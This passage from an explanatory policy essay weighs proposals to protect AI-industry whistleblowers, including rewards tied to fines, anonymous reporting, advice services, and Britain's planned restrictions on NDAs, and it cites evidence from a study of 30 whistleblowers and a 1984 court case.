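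At least 13 of the 30 people in the study had to overcome a fear of retaliation, 12 doubted that anyone would act on their report, and 14 faced social pressure. At least five feared legal consequences, 12 did not, and the rest of the cases are unclear. Because all 30 spoke up, the study can't show how many others stayed silent for fear of a lawsuit. But it suggests that removing the legal risk would leave much of the pressure in place. For example, an AI researcher whose friends all work at the same three companies might keep quiet even with complete legal protection.

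Beri and Baker want the office to pay whistleblowers a share of any fine. The SEC pays 10–30%, and they suggest a larger share for AI because whistleblowers there give up such well-paid careers. Only four people in their sample had used a procedure that could have paid them, so the sample provides little evidence about whether payment works. Beri and Baker rely instead on economic theory, experiments that mostly find that rewards increase reporting, and the SEC's record.

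A whistleblower's reward is limited by the size of the fine. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share of one fine would be $300,000, much less than the $1.7 million that Kokotajlo expected to lose. If the company had broken no law, there would be no fine to share. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives a similar reason why Grassley's bill offers no reward: Congress normally creates rewards when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not yet done for AI. Beri and Baker recommend fines high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.

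Rewards also attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that these do little harm as long as the office rejects them, because companies lose their reason to obey the law only if they expect to be fined whether or not they obey it. But identifying false reports takes the office a lot of work. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. Critics say that 30 to 50 employees sort these tips, which would mean at least 500 each per year. An AI office would get fewer tips, but many would need an expert to assess them, and AI companies are competing to hire the same experts.

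The office would also accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or a secure website. Only four people in the sample sought anonymity, and two were later identified. All four had gone to journalists or WikiLeaks, so their cases provide little evidence of how well a government office could protect a source's identity. If only a few people at a frontier developer know about the failed test, no website can hide which of them reported it.

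Beri and Baker also propose witness protection for people who receive threats of violence and possibly visas for whistleblowers abroad. An advice service would be more practical for most researchers. It could tell someone whether she has reasonable cause before she risks anything, which would reduce mistaken reports as well as fear. It could also tell her which parts of her evidence her employer might call a trade secret, but like the rewards, it wouldn't stop the employer from suing her.

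### Britain's plan to restrict NDAs

Britain needs Grassley's central reform less, because British whistleblower law already protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger is legal. The law also protects some disclosures to the press, usually if the worker has already told her employer or an official body, or reasonably expects retaliation if she does. She must also have acted reasonably and not for personal gain.

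In November 2026 the British government announced a plan to restrict NDAs. Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Meta executive whom an arbitration order stopped from promoting her book, called for it to cover AI insiders too. The British campaign against NDAs has mostly been about bullying by bosses and sexual harassment. For example, the Employment Rights Act 2025 contains a ban on agreements that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination. A rule limited to those subjects would not free an AI researcher to say that her manager ignored her test results.

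Existing law might protect her if she reported the results, but she would have to work out whether they show a danger to health or safety, whether she has chosen a permitted recipient, and whether a judge would agree. A ban on the contract term would spare her some of that. It would most help people like Sofia Liguori, whose objection to Google's military work may not count as a protected disclosure.

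Extending these protections to AI would require a limit, because otherwise a departing engineer could publish a model's design and call it a safety warning. The government could void NDAs only to the extent that they hide safety failures, incidents and broken commitments, and leave them in force for training methods. That distinction would still be difficult to apply when the design itself is dangerous, as some of OpenAI's researchers believed in 2026.

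If NDAs were restricted, employers could still use non-competes, which keep some of Google DeepMind's London staff out of work for up to a year, and could still sue for breach of confidence, which in Britain doesn't require a contract. But British judges can refuse to enforce a duty of confidence when the public interest is strong enough. In Lion Laboratories v Evans (1984), two former employees of a maker of breath-testing machines gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed the newspaper to use them because drivers might be convicted on faulty readings, even though the company had not committed any crime. A researcher who revealed that a model had failed its safety tests could rely on the same reasoning, but only after her former employer had sued her.
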